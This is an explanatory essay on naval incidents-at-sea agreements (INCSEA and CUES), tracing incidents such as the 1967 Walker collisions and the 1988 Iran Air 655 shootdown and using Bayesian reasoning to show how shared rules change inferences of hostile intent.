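# Incidents at sea agreements and shared signals for reading hostile intent

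## The agreements and the problem they were written for

The Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) is a 1972 accord in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for their warships and military aircraft when they meet on or over the high seas. Russia has since taken the Soviet Union's place in it. The member navies of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium approved the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) in April 2014. Both are confidence-building measures, meant to make military behaviour easier to read without requiring countries to give up or move ships or missiles. The Federation of American Scientists describes INCSEA's aim as reducing the chance of conflict "by accident, miscalculation, or the failure of communication".

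Rival navies spend much of peacetime within sight of each other, watching and obstructing each other's ships. Each captain has orders for what to do if the other side turns dangerous, but doesn't know what the other captain's orders are. Two collisions in 1967 show that this can be dangerous even when neither side wants a fight.

### The USS Walker in the Sea of Japan

On 9 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer began following the American aircraft carrier Hornet and its three escorts in the Sea of Japan. The naval historian David Winkler reconstructed what happened next in *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (Naval Historical Foundation, 2016). On the morning of 10 May Commander McClaren of the destroyer Walker received orders to take over "shouldering", which meant putting his ship between the Soviet destroyer and the carrier and crowding the Soviet ship until it turned away.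 Over the next two hours one observer counted fourteen approaches to within 100 yards, two of them to within fifty feet. Shortly after eleven the ships scraped along each other for about a minute. The Walker lost a radio antenna and had a paint locker crushed, and the Soviet ship's boat was left dangling in the water. Nobody appeared to be hurt.

The Soviet captain's orders became public almost forty years after the collision. *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) draws on the memoir of Anatoly Sobolev, who commanded the destroyer. (His ship was the Veskii. The US Navy took it for the Besslednyi, probably because both had worn the number 022 at different times.) Sobolev had been told to monitor the Hornet's group. Intelligence officers on board also wanted photographs of the Davidson, a new type of American escort, and he needed to get within 200 to 300 metres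 to take them. Since Sobolev had orders to come close and the American captain had orders to keep him out, their ships could collide even if both men followed their instructions exactly.

Officials in Washington were guessing at the cause. Streifer and Sabitov list the theories that the *New York Times* collected at the time: a captain under general orders to harass had misjudged his distance, Moscow wanted a political incident over Vietnam, or the Soviets were retaliating for American planes that had buzzed Soviet ships on their way to North Vietnam. None of these theories involves photography. Sobolev's memoir is partisan, and he blames the Walker for everything, so it is better evidence of his orders than of which ship hit the other.

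On 11 May the Walker collided with another Soviet destroyer. By the American account, the Soviet ship was off the Walker's starboard bow and swung left across its path. The Walker's officer of the deck signalled "You are standing into danger" and "Do not cross ahead of me", and sounded six short blasts before the ships hit. The collision left holes above the waterline in both ships. Admiral Gorshkov, the commander-in-chief of the Soviet Navy, told *Izvestia* that the Walker had run into the other ship while overtaking it.

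Each navy then offered the other's precautions as proof of a plan. The Americans noticed that the second Soviet destroyer had closed all its hatches and made its lifeboat ready before the collision. It also flashed an accusation within two minutes of the impact, which McClaren thought was possible only if somebody had prepared the message beforehand. Gorshkov pointed out that the Walker had approached with its fenders already lowered. But a crew that has been crowded for two days, or has heard about a scrape the day before, will naturally shut hatches and hang out fenders.

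The commander of the US Seventh Fleet blamed the Soviet ships for both collisions and placed no blame on McClaren. *Pravda* called the American actions deliberate and provocative. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted American captains to have specific guidance for protecting their ships, including the use of their weapons. Gorshkov responded by asking readers to imagine warships opening fire whenever they collided.

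### What the existing rules left out

Ford was proposing a change to standing rules, which are instructions fixed in advance that tell a commander what he may do without asking. For armed forces these are the rules of engagement, and they depend on the ideas of a hostile act and hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against a unit. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force, which a commander has to infer from behaviour before any attack has come. Almost all the difficulty lies in judging intent, but a hostile act is not always clear either, as in the Walker case, because an accidental ramming does the same damage as a deliberate one but is not a use of force.

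Judging hostile intent correctly matters a great deal because the rules can require a response. Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, notes that the present American standing rules require commanders, not just permit them, to defend themselves against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. He asks at what point an attack aircraft making a high-speed pass at deck level demonstrates hostile intent. He has no answer, and a captain with only a few seconds to decide would probably struggle to find one.

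Ships of all nations already shared some rules. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, known as COLREGS or the Rules of the Road, bind warships and merchant ships alike. They settle which of two ships must give way and which must hold its course and speed. The current regulations date from October 1972, five months after INCSEA, so the crews of 1967 were working from an earlier version. Ships also shared the International Code of Signals, a set of flag, light and radio signals. Each signal has a complete meaning, so two crews with no common language can still warn each other to keep clear.

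Both sides invoked the collision rules on 11 May 1967, but doing so didn't help them. The Soviet destroyer signalled that the Walker had started by violating the Rules of the Road. Twenty minutes later the Walker replied that the Soviet ship had broken Rule 21 by failing to hold its course and speed. These charges could both be true. An overtaking ship must keep clear, and the ship ahead of it must not change course. If Gorshkov was right about the overtaking and the Americans were right about the swing to the left, each ship had broken a rule.

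More fundamentally, collision rules assume that both captains want to get past each other. A captain ordered to shoulder another ship means to get in its way, and one ordered to photograph it means to stay close. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), the instruction that tells American commanders how to apply INCSEA, acknowledges that the Rules of the Road do not fully account for surveillance.

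Formations are another gap, because the rules on giving way apply between individual ships, while a carrier and its escorts move as a group. An outside ship can pass through the middle and disrupt the whole formation while still following the rules towards each ship. INCSEA therefore contains a separate promise not to manoeuvre in a way that would "hinder the evolution of the formations" of the other party (quoted in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*).

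According to the Navy's instruction, there are no internationally recognised rules of conduct for aircraft near ships or other aircraft. That mattered in the same waters in 1967. A former technician on the Hornet recalled Soviet bombers making what he took for fake attack runs over the carrier, in a reader's comment under Winkler's article. The comment is weak evidence because it was posted decades later, but it describes the kind of behaviour that the collision rules do not cover.

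Pan (2014) made a similar argument to Chinese readers when CUES was introduced. "Maritime Security Cooperation", published in the *Beijing Review*, explained that naval ships on patrol should generally follow the collision rules too, but that warships differ from ordinary vessels in some respects.

### From an American proposal to a Moscow signature

The United States proposed talks on safety at sea in the spring of 1968, probably in April. The U.S. Navy's instruction gives that month and says the invitation followed a series of incidents in the Sea of Japan. Winkler, in a paper printed in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), dates the proposal to 16 April and cites a State Department record of a 1970 conversation about it. The Federation of American Scientists gives March, but its account also differs from Winkler's on the first round of talks, which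 it puts on 1 October 1971 rather than in the middle of that month.

For two and a half years Moscow did not take up the offer. Then, on 10 November 1970, Georgi Korniyenko of the Soviet foreign ministry told the American chargé d'affaires, Boris Klosson, that the Soviet Union was ready to meet. The day before, a Soviet destroyer had cut across the bows of the British carrier Ark Royal during flight operations in the Mediterranean. The carrier struck it, and two Soviet sailors died. Klosson wondered whether the collision had prompted the reply, or whether Moscow wanted to make up for its handling of an American general whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia in October. Winkler reasonably rejects the first explanation because no government bureaucracy reacts overnight. He thinks the general's release, due on 10 November, gave the Soviets a convenient moment to announce something they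 wanted anyway.

Winkler offers several motives for the Soviets, and the best anecdote supports the most practical one. During the first round of talks, an American delegate, Captain Robert Congdon, met a young Soviet commander in Leningrad whose hands were shaking. An older Soviet captain took Congdon aside and explained that the fleet had grown so fast that the navy had given its new missile ships to officers in their early thirties. The navy worried that some of them lacked the maturity and shiphandling skill for the job. Congdon was paraphrasing from memory two decades later, but the explanation is more credible because it was so unflattering for a Soviet officer to volunteer.

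The other motives rest more on inference. The Soviet merchant fleet had grown from two million deadweight tons at the end of the Second World War to more than thirteen million by the early 1970s, and it was vulnerable. Gorshkov complained in print that American warplanes shadowed and intimidated cargo ships. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* records Premier Kosygin's complaint that an American destroyer had collided with a Soviet merchant vessel and that Washington had blamed the Soviet ship instead of apologising. But if protecting merchant ships was the main aim, the 1972 text served it poorly, since the two governments did not extend its protection to non-military ships until a protocol of May 1973. Winkler also suggests that the Soviet Navy, long the junior service at home, liked being the only branch with a direct line to its American counterpart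 and was flattered to be treated as the equal of a stronger fleet. Both sides also wanted to avoid a war over a minor collision.

American aims are easier to document. The US Navy wanted an end to the harassment of its carriers, which according to Winkler had included aimed weapons, flares, searchlights and dangerous manoeuvres during flight and refuelling operations. It also wanted to keep watching the Soviets at close range. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (February 1971) ordered a study of the American position and singled out "the military and intelligence factors involved" for examination. The Americans also took part in these confrontations. Admiral Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy during the talks, had himself faced down a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962. He called the whole business a "running game of chicken" and admitted that it took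 two to play.

The first round took place in Moscow in October 1971, with John Warner, then Under Secretary of the Navy, leading the American side. It went better than Washington had prepared for. Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, a set of White House papers from early November, shows that the two delegations had signed a provisional understanding that covered all the major American objectives. This was partly because the Soviets had agreed to put off discussing encounters between aircraft, the subject they cared about and Warner had no authority to discuss. Warner expected them to want something in return at the next round. A week later Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, ordered a study of the aircraft questions and of whether a deal should be an understanding between the two navies or an agreement between governments.

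The agreement would be between governments. The second round of talks took place in Washington in May 1972, days before President Nixon left for his summit with Leonid Brezhnev. The Soviets dropped, for the time being, their demand for fixed minimum distances between ships. On 25 May in Moscow, Warner, by now Secretary of the Navy, signed the agreement with Admiral Gorshkov, who five years earlier had accused the Walker's captain of malice. It entered into force that day, according to the catalogue entry for the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972).

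### A code for the western Pacific

CUES took much longer to develop, and sources disagree about who originated it. Le Mière (2014), in *Managing unplanned encounters at sea*, an International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis, says the symposium had been discussing it since 2000. Zhou (2014), then a fellow of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, traces it in *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* to a 1994 New Zealand proposal and calls the 2014 text a new edition. The Centre for China Analysis and Strategy in India credits Australia instead. Either account is compatible with the symposium's discussions starting in 2000.

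When the navies met in Thailand in 2012, China alone rejected the text. Le Mière reports that Ding Yiping, vice-commander of the Chinese navy, later said the word "code" suggested something legally binding. In 2014 China hosted the meeting, Ding presided, and the navies approved the document with "code" still in its title. In early 2013 a Chinese warship had locked its fire-control radar, which tracks a target precisely enough to guide weapons onto it, on a Japanese ship, and a Japanese helicopter had been targeted in the same way. In December 2013 a Chinese naval vessel had nearly collided with the American cruiser Cowpens. These incidents may have helped change China's position, but hosting the meeting may have mattered as much.

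The vote took place in Qingdao on 22 April 2014. Zhou says that all 21 member states voted in favour, while the U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Navy Leaders Agree to Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea* (2014) reports "an overwhelming majority". Some press reports overstated the event. People's Daily Online's *Regional naval code inked* (2014) said that the members had signed up to a deal and ratified it, and called it the "Code for Unalerted Encounters at Sea". According to the Pacific Fleet, the members voted to endorse a document that is not legally binding.

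INCSEA is an agreement between two governments that bans particular gestures, prescribes signals and advance warnings, and brings the two navies together every year to go through complaints. CUES is a voluntary set of safety procedures, radio routines and manoeuvring instructions for naval ships and aircraft that meet by chance. Zhou's summary of it includes advice against simulating attacks by aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radars, so Le Mière's view that it did not regulate behaviour at all goes too far. Admiral Greenert, then head of the US Navy, told the delegates in Qingdao that the real challenge would come afterwards, in training the officers who would use it.

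## How a commander infers intent, and how shared rules change the inference

A captain cannot see a foreign warship's orders and has to infer them from how the ship moves, where it points its weapons and what it transmits. Nearly every sign of an attack could also mean something less serious.

| What the captain observes | Why an attacker would do it | Why someone with no plan to fire would do it |
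|---|---|---|
| A course straight towards him | To get within range | To photograph him or crowd him, or because he is in the way |
| High or rising speed | To cut his time to react | To keep up with him, or to frighten him |
| Guns or launchers pointing at him | To fire | To practise, intimidate or warn |
| Fire-control radar on his ship | To guide a weapon | To practise, intimidate or warn |
| No answer on the radio | To give nothing away | Wrong frequency, a busy crew or no common language |

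The word "warn" is in the table because navies do use weapons to warn. In the 1980s American ships in the Persian Gulf had orders to give a more noticeable warning if an approaching craft ignored the radio. They could lock on with fire-control radar, turn to clear their weapons' line of fire, shoot flares, shine searchlights, swing their guns round to aim, and fire warning shots. An American captain would do all this to avoid a fight, but the other captain would see much the same thing if the Americans were about to attack.

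Those orders appear in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of an inquiry Rear Admiral William Fogarty led after an American cruiser shot down an airliner. The cruiser's computers had recorded its sensor data, so Fogarty could compare it with what the crew believed they were seeing.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

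On the morning of 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used, and flew towards the ship. About seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

Before the Airbus left the ground, the crew already had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. After an Iraqi aircraft struck the American frigate Stark in May 1987, commanders in the Gulf had received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. They also had orders to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

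The first serious mistake was misidentifying the aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders that reply to a radio query with a code, and a sailor on the Vincennes briefly saw a military code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner sent only its civilian code from take-off until the missiles hit. According to Fogarty, the sailor had left his equipment querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew on, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried back a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard, but nobody else in the room questioned the identification.

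In the last minute before the launch, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The recorded data show it climbing steadily past 12,000 feet. Three other crew members supported the petty officer, though Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that view independently. Another man remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, which was its height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

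Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer, once sure he was watching an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, a process they called "scenario fulfillment". The political scientist Robert Jervis had proposed more generally that the more ambiguous the data are, the more a person's existing theory shapes how he reads them.

Several facts could have counted in the airliner's favour, but the Americans had a reason to discount each. The ship detected no radar signals from the aircraft, but an F-14 can attack with its radar off. The aircraft was inside a civil air corridor, but corridors covered at least half the Gulf and an attacker might hide in one. It was sending a civilian code, but anyone could send one. A standing order even warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment, and on that assumption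 a pilot could do very little to show that he was harmless.

The frigate Sides was about 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the Airbus was no threat, partly because it gave off no radar signals. The crew of the Vincennes had also noticed this but explained it away. The Sides captain was in an easier position, since the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle.

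### Why the radio calls failed

The Americans called the aircraft five times on the military emergency frequency and four times on the civil one, according to Fogarty's summary. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, counted seven and four in its own inquiry, according to UPI (1988). The difference matters little, because the airliner could not receive the military frequency. American commanders had briefed newly arrived ships that on this frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". Silence there therefore could not distinguish a fighter from an airliner, but Rogers still listed the unanswered warnings on both frequencies among his reasons for firing.

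Calls on the civil frequency should have reached the pilots, because Iran Air had told its crews to monitor it at all times over the Gulf. The ICAO team thought the pilots either were not listening so early in the flight or did not realise the calls were for them. Fogarty thought they were probably not listening, since they were busy climbing and had to talk to two sets of controllers. A former Iran Air pilot who had flown the route gave a similar account in the Los Angeles Times' *The Tragedy of Flight 655*.

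Even a crew that was listening would have had trouble telling which warnings were meant for it. One call began "Unknown aircraft on course 206, speed 316", which left every pilot in the area to work out whether it meant him. The calls on the military frequency were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*, and no airline pilot would have answered to that. Only one warning specifically identified Flight 655, and it came from the Sides about 40 seconds before the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says*. The Vincennes also could not listen to the pilots' routine talk with air traffic control. American ships in the Gulf each had only one radio that could receive civil channels. They kept it on the emergency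 frequency, and retuning it could take an hour or more.

One Iranian aircraft did answer that morning, a military patrol plane challenged by name as an "Iranian P-3". Its crew said they were on a search mission and would stay clear. An officer advising Rogers still took the plane's movements as a sign that it was guiding an attack.

The Americans' recent experience may also have misled them. In the month before the shooting, their ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, including Iranian military aircraft 125 times and airliners twice. An officer who knew only that his ship was challenging an aircraft would therefore expect it to be military. Yet airliners were common in the region, with at least 1,775 commercial flights passing through Oman's control centre alone in one week that July.

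Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, but might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computers alone. The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought that even without the F-14 label the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would probably have done the same. All of them were American officers judging an American captain, and Crowe put the principal responsibility on Iran. The ICAO Council's resolution of March 1989, reprinted in ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), also called the destruction accidental but named "errors in identification" as a cause. Crowe's view is more worrying for anyone trying to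 prevent a repetition, because it implies that better readings would not have saved the airliner.

### The Black Sea, September 2022

Unlike Rogers, who misread a stranger, a Russian pilot seems to have misread his own controller in September 2022. Two Russian Su-27 fighters met a British RC-135 surveillance plane, which can carry a crew of up to 30, in international airspace over the Black Sea. According to three Western defence sources cited in BBC News' *Rogue Russian pilot tried to shoot down RAF aircraft in 2022* (2023), one of the Russian pilots believed he had permission to fire and launched two missiles. The Week's *Russian pilot 'tried to shoot down RAF plane'* reports that the controller had said something like "you have the target". The other pilot did not take this as an order to shoot and swore at his colleague. The first missile missed and the second dropped off the wing.

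Lawless (2023) reports in *Russian pilot tried to shoot down a British spy plane last fall* that Russia blamed a technical malfunction and that Ben Wallace, then the British defence secretary, told Parliament that British analysis agreed. The other version depends on anonymous sources describing intercepted radio traffic, but it is detailed, and both governments had an obvious interest in an explanation that required no response. If that version is right, the British crew could have known exactly what Moscow intended and still have come under fire. An agreement between two navies about gestures would not have helped, because the unclear words passed between a Russian controller and a Russian pilot.

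### Putting numbers on a gesture

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a clue ought to move a captain's estimate. In its odds form it reads:

*odds of attack after the clue = odds of attack before the clue × (chance of the clue in an attack ÷ chance of the clue in a peaceful meeting)*

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the clue should not change the commander's estimate of hostile intent, however sinister it feels. The ratio was roughly 1 for silence on the military frequency.

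The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose one meeting in 1,000 is the start of an attack, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 999. Suppose also that attackers train their guns on the other ship in 90% of attacks, and that peaceful ships do so in 30% of meetings, to practise or to intimidate. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 30 = 3. When the captain sees the guns swing round, the odds rise to 3 to 999, or a chance of about 0.3%, so an attack is more likely than before but still very unlikely.

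If the two navies agree to ban the gesture and the peaceful rate drops to 0.6%, the ratio becomes 90 ÷ 0.6 = 150, and the gesture now implies about a 13% chance of attack. Attackers may adapt, since aiming early would reveal their intent. If they train their guns beforehand in only 50% of attacks, the ratio falls to about 83 and the chance of attack to about 8%.

| Per 100,000 meetings (illustrative) | Attacks with guns trained | Peaceful meetings with guns trained | Chance of attack if guns are trained | Chance of attack if they are not |
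|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 90 | 29,970 | 0.3% | 0.014% |
| Ban | 90 | 599 | 13% | 0.010% |
| Ban, and attackers adapt | 50 | 599 | 8% | 0.050% |

The ban eliminates about 98% of the false alarms and makes each remaining alarm more than forty times as likely to mean an attack. Whether this helps depends on how the captain responds. Before the ban, a captain who would fire at anything above a 10% chance of attack would never have fired because of trained guns alone. After it, if attackers have not adapted, he would fire on all 599 of the peaceful ships that broke the rule. A captain who wanted to be at least half sure would hold his fire in every row of the table. For him the ban is almost entirely beneficial, because he faces far fewer false alarms and has more reason to investigate each alarm. So a ban is safest for captains who treat a forbidden gesture as a reason to get on the radio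 and look for a second clue.

The last column shows a less obvious drawback of the ban. Once attackers adapt, guns that stay pointing fore and aft are less reassuring than they were before the ban, because half of all attacks now begin with the guns in that position.

The captain also has to be right about how well the other side keeps the rule. If he believes peaceful ships train their guns 0.6% of the time when they still do it 30% of the time, he will put the danger at 13% when it is really 0.3%. Something like this happened with Flight 655. In September 1987 the United States had issued a notice telling aircraft in the Gulf to listen on the emergency frequencies, so the American captains could reasonably read silence as a bad sign. But if busy pilots do not follow such a rule, their silence will look more suspicious than it is.

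Clues are often related, and a commander who treats them as independent can overestimate the chance of attack. If fire-control radar also had a ratio of 150, and the two clues were independent, seeing both would raise the chance of attack to about 96%. But a captain with orders to intimidate will aim his guns and switch on his radar for the same reason, so the second gesture adds little to the first. On the Vincennes, the petty officer who reported that the aircraft was diving already believed it was an F-14, so the F-14 label and the dive reports were less independent than they sounded.

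The likelihood of an attack before any signal is seen matters as much as the signal itself. In a crisis where one meeting in ten is an attack, the chance that a ship training its guns is attacking is 25% without the ban and 94% with it. A gesture that would prompt an angry radio call in a quiet year could lead a commander to sink the other ship during a crisis.

### Signals and indices

According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, Jervis's 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* distinguished two kinds of evidence: signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap", and indices, which are too hard to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. A flag hoist that means "I have no hostile intentions" would be a signal, while a ship's need to find and track its target before it can hit anything is an index.

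Guns trained on another ship are ambiguous evidence of hostile intent. A crew can easily aim a gun without intending to fire it, but an attacker has to aim before firing and can only delay that step. A ban on aiming guns at other ships makes the act stronger evidence of an attack if peaceful ships comply, because attackers still have to do it.

New weapons can make an index of hostile intent unreliable. The US Department of Defense investigation cites Iran's Maverick missiles, which are guided by television. The crew launching one has to keep the target in sight but does not have to illuminate it with radar, so a captain who waits to detect fire-control radar before treating the crew as a threat could react too late.

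Fogarty's best candidate for an index of peaceful intent was altitude. He thought American ships would probably not see an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, and he recommended that airliners climb to at least that height over land before crossing the Gulf. An airliner can do this by taking a less direct climb. An attacker can also fly that high, but to hit a ship he has to come closer and usually lower, so staying high means giving up the attack.

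### Why a hostile captain would send the reassuring signal

The flag hoist and the high-flying airliner differ in who would find the message worth sending. Suppose a captain gains something from looking peaceful, because the other side relaxes. Peaceful and hostile captains will behave differently if the peaceful captain has to give up less than that gain to look peaceful and the hostile captain has to give up more. If both would give up less than they gain, both will look peaceful and the observer will learn nothing.

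In a 1997 paper on foreign policy, the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can make a signal costly. It can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as moving troops, or tie its hands by making a public statement that will hurt it later if it backs down. Fearon was writing about threats, but the same reasoning applies to reassurance. A ship that keeps well away with its weapons stowed gives up time and position that it would need for a surprise attack.

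Some peaceful captains cannot keep their distance. Sobolev, the Soviet destroyer captain of 1967, could not have taken his photographs from a safe distance, so he came as close as an attacker might have. Distance rules separate peaceful ships from hostile ones only if peaceful ships can follow them and still carry out their governments' orders. The United States has set a distance rule unilaterally. Seapower's *Navy Issues 100 Meter Standoff Warning in Central Command AOR* reports that the Navy published a stand-off distance around its ships in the Middle East and advised other vessels to state their intentions. A boat inside 100 metres then looks more threatening than it did before, provided its crew has heard of the rule.

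Radio messages and flag hoists take almost no effort to send, so a hostile captain would send the reassuring one. As the table of odds shows, if attackers and peaceful ships are equally likely to signal "no hostile intentions", the likelihood ratio is 1 and the receiving captain's estimate should not change. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the general case in 1982, using a model in which an informed sender can send any message without effort or penalty to a receiver who must act on it. The message can convey more when their interests are closer, and it conveys nothing if their interests are too far apart.

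Words alone can still be informative if lying has consequences later. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager considers threats between states that have a wider relationship to lose. Making a threat risks a breach over other matters too, which can deter a state that doesn't care enough about the disputed issue, so the other side can learn something from the threat. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, reaches a related result for states that bargain over two issues at once, where statements alone can change beliefs dramatically. Navies that meet every month have something similar to lose. If a captain signals an exercise and uses it as cover for harassment, the other navy will stop believing later exercise signals, even honest ones.

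That threat does little to deter a captain who is about to start a war, since he will not need anybody's trust the next day. A shared vocabulary is therefore poor protection against a planned surprise attack, but much better protection against the ordinary dangers of ships operating close together. When a captain signals that he is about to turn to port, the other captain can believe him even if their governments are rivals, because lying could get his own ship rammed.

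## Rules of conduct: keeping clear and the banned gestures

INCSEA's first rule of conduct, in Article II, requires each government to instruct its captains to observe the existing collision regulations strictly, in letter and in spirit. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, treats this as a stopgap because, in his view, American and Soviet ships had no duty to follow COLREGS before they took effect in July 1977. That is true only of the new version of the regulations, since an earlier one, which the crews of 1967 had argued over, was already in use.

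The word "spirit" also covers misuse of a safety rule that breaks no rule as written. When two ships under power cross, the one that has the other on its right must normally give way. A captain can therefore deliberately disrupt a foreign warship by placing his ship off its right side and waiting for it to turn.

### Staying out of the way

Article III requires ships operating near each other to remain well clear, except when the collision rules require one of them to hold its course and speed. The exception exists because the ship giving way needs to know where the other will be. If both swerve, they may turn into each other.

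Ships must stay well clear of others that are launching aircraft or refuelling at sea, and must not hinder them. These ships can't easily dodge, because a carrier usually has to steam into the wind to operate its aircraft, and two ships refuelling side by side have hoses strung between them. Ships must also not hinder formations, but formations may not manoeuvre in internationally recognised traffic lanes, where they would get in the way of merchant ships.

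The rule on surveillance allows the two navies to keep watching each other. The watching ship must "stay at a distance which avoids the risk of collision", in the wording Raynova quotes, and must not endanger the ship it is watching or embarrass it (hamper its movements, in sailors' usage). Under this rule Sobolev could probably have taken his photographs from 200 or 300 metres if he had held a steady parallel course. McClaren's orders to shoulder him would have been much harder to reconcile with the duty to remain well clear.

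The trouble in 1967 started with the orders, so it makes sense to fix the orders as well. The U.S. Navy requires its headquarters to be as explicit as possible when assigning tasks that could bring American and Russian units close together. Fleet commanders must also issue guidance for surveillance missions. These requirements should keep captains from receiving orders they can carry out only by breaking the agreement.

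Article IV, on aircraft, is vaguer. Pilots must use "the greatest caution and prudence" when they approach the other side's ships and aircraft, especially ships that are launching or landing planes. They may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them, and they must show navigation lights in the dark. In February 2017, according to Moss's article for the U.S. Naval Institute, a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the American destroyer Porter, at a height of 300 feet and a speed of more than 500 knots. A straight pass is not aerobatics, and without some sign of aiming it may not be a simulated attack either. The American objection would then depend on the "caution and prudence" rule, and a Russian pilot confident in his flying might sincerely believe he had followed it.

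### The banned gestures

The 1972 text bans three gestures by ships. They may not simulate an attack by pointing a gun, torpedo tube, missile launcher or other weapon at the other side's ships and aircraft. They may not launch objects towards passing ships. They also may not light up the other ship's navigation bridge, because a searchlight at night can blind the officers trying to judge the distance between the ships.

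In 1973 the two governments extended part of this list to merchant ships and other non-military vessels. The U.S. Marine Corps (2022), in a naval law handbook shared with the Navy and Coast Guard, describes the extension as covering aimed weapons and hazardous objects, without mentioning searchlights.

The later additions are harder to date. The U.S. Navy's 2008 instruction also prohibits firing signal flares dangerously towards Russian units, lighting up cockpits, using lasers in a way that injures people or damages equipment, and intentionally interfering with communications. Raynova, however, states that the US–Russian agreement has no clause on lasers or signal rockets, although Russia's later agreements with most other countries do. The most likely explanation is that she used the 1972 text, while the Navy used the text as amended by an exchange of diplomatic notes in 1998. Those notes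 are the probable source of the new bans, since the 1973 protocol was about non-military ships. The Navy's list is the better guide to what an American captain has to do, because it comes from his own orders.

Two of these subjects predate 1998. The Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which the American and Soviet military chiefs signed in June 1989, already dealt with lasers and with interference in command networks. Its procedure allows for honest mistakes, which is sensible because crews also use lasers for routine jobs such as measuring distance. If one side reports that a laser is endangering its people, the other must investigate and switch the laser off if it could do harm.

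Even a ban on aiming guns takes some judgement to apply. When a warship turns, its guns sweep across whatever is alongside, even if nobody is aiming them. The U.S. Navy therefore tells crews who want to report that another ship aimed its guns at them to film the weapons moving and record their own ship's motion.

The bans also limit how a captain can warn off another ship. American crews in the Persian Gulf warned off other craft by training guns or searchlights on them, but a captain who did this to a Soviet ship would have risked breaking INCSEA. He had to signal with flags, a lamp or the radio instead, which is an improvement only if the other crew understands the signal.

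Section 2 of CUES covers much of the same ground. Its English wording appears in *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), a Japanese blogger's bilingual transcription.

| Conduct | INCSEA | CUES, section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rules | Strict observance (1972) | Navies "expected to comply" |
| Formations | Do not hinder them (1972) | Single ships should keep out of the way early, but the formation must still avoid a collision |
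| Distance | Remain well clear, with no number (1972) | Keep a safe distance, judged from a list of factors |
| Exercises with submarines | Show warning signals (1972) | Consider showing them |
| Aiming weapons | Banned (1972), extended to non-military ships (1973) | Avoid, and the same for fire-control radar |
| Launching objects | Banned towards passing ships (1972), signal flares added (probably 1998) | Avoid, except for distress signals |
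| Lighting up bridges and cockpits | Bridges banned (1972), cockpits added (probably 1998) | Avoid both |
| Harmful lasers | Banned (probably 1998) | Avoid |
| Aerobatics | Banned over ships (1972) | Avoid near ships |
| Interference with communications | Banned if intentional (probably 1998) | Find the source, tell it and ask it to fix the problem |

"Avoid" in the right-hand column is a little stronger than the wording in CUES, which lists these gestures as actions that "the prudent commander might generally avoid". That leaves a captain plenty of room to make exceptions. CUES advises against the gestures because other crews could misinterpret them, so a captain can follow the advice without admitting that he ever meant harm.

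Governments nevertheless treat the list as more binding than it is. In February 2020 a Chinese destroyer shone a laser at an American P-8A patrol aircraft about 380 miles west of Guam. The U.S. Pacific Fleet said this violated CUES, Seapower reported. Strictly speaking, the list is only a suggestion, and it covers lasers only when they are used in a way that causes harm or damage. But the Chinese navy had approved the list in a Chinese port six years earlier, so the Americans could base their complaint on wording that China had already accepted.

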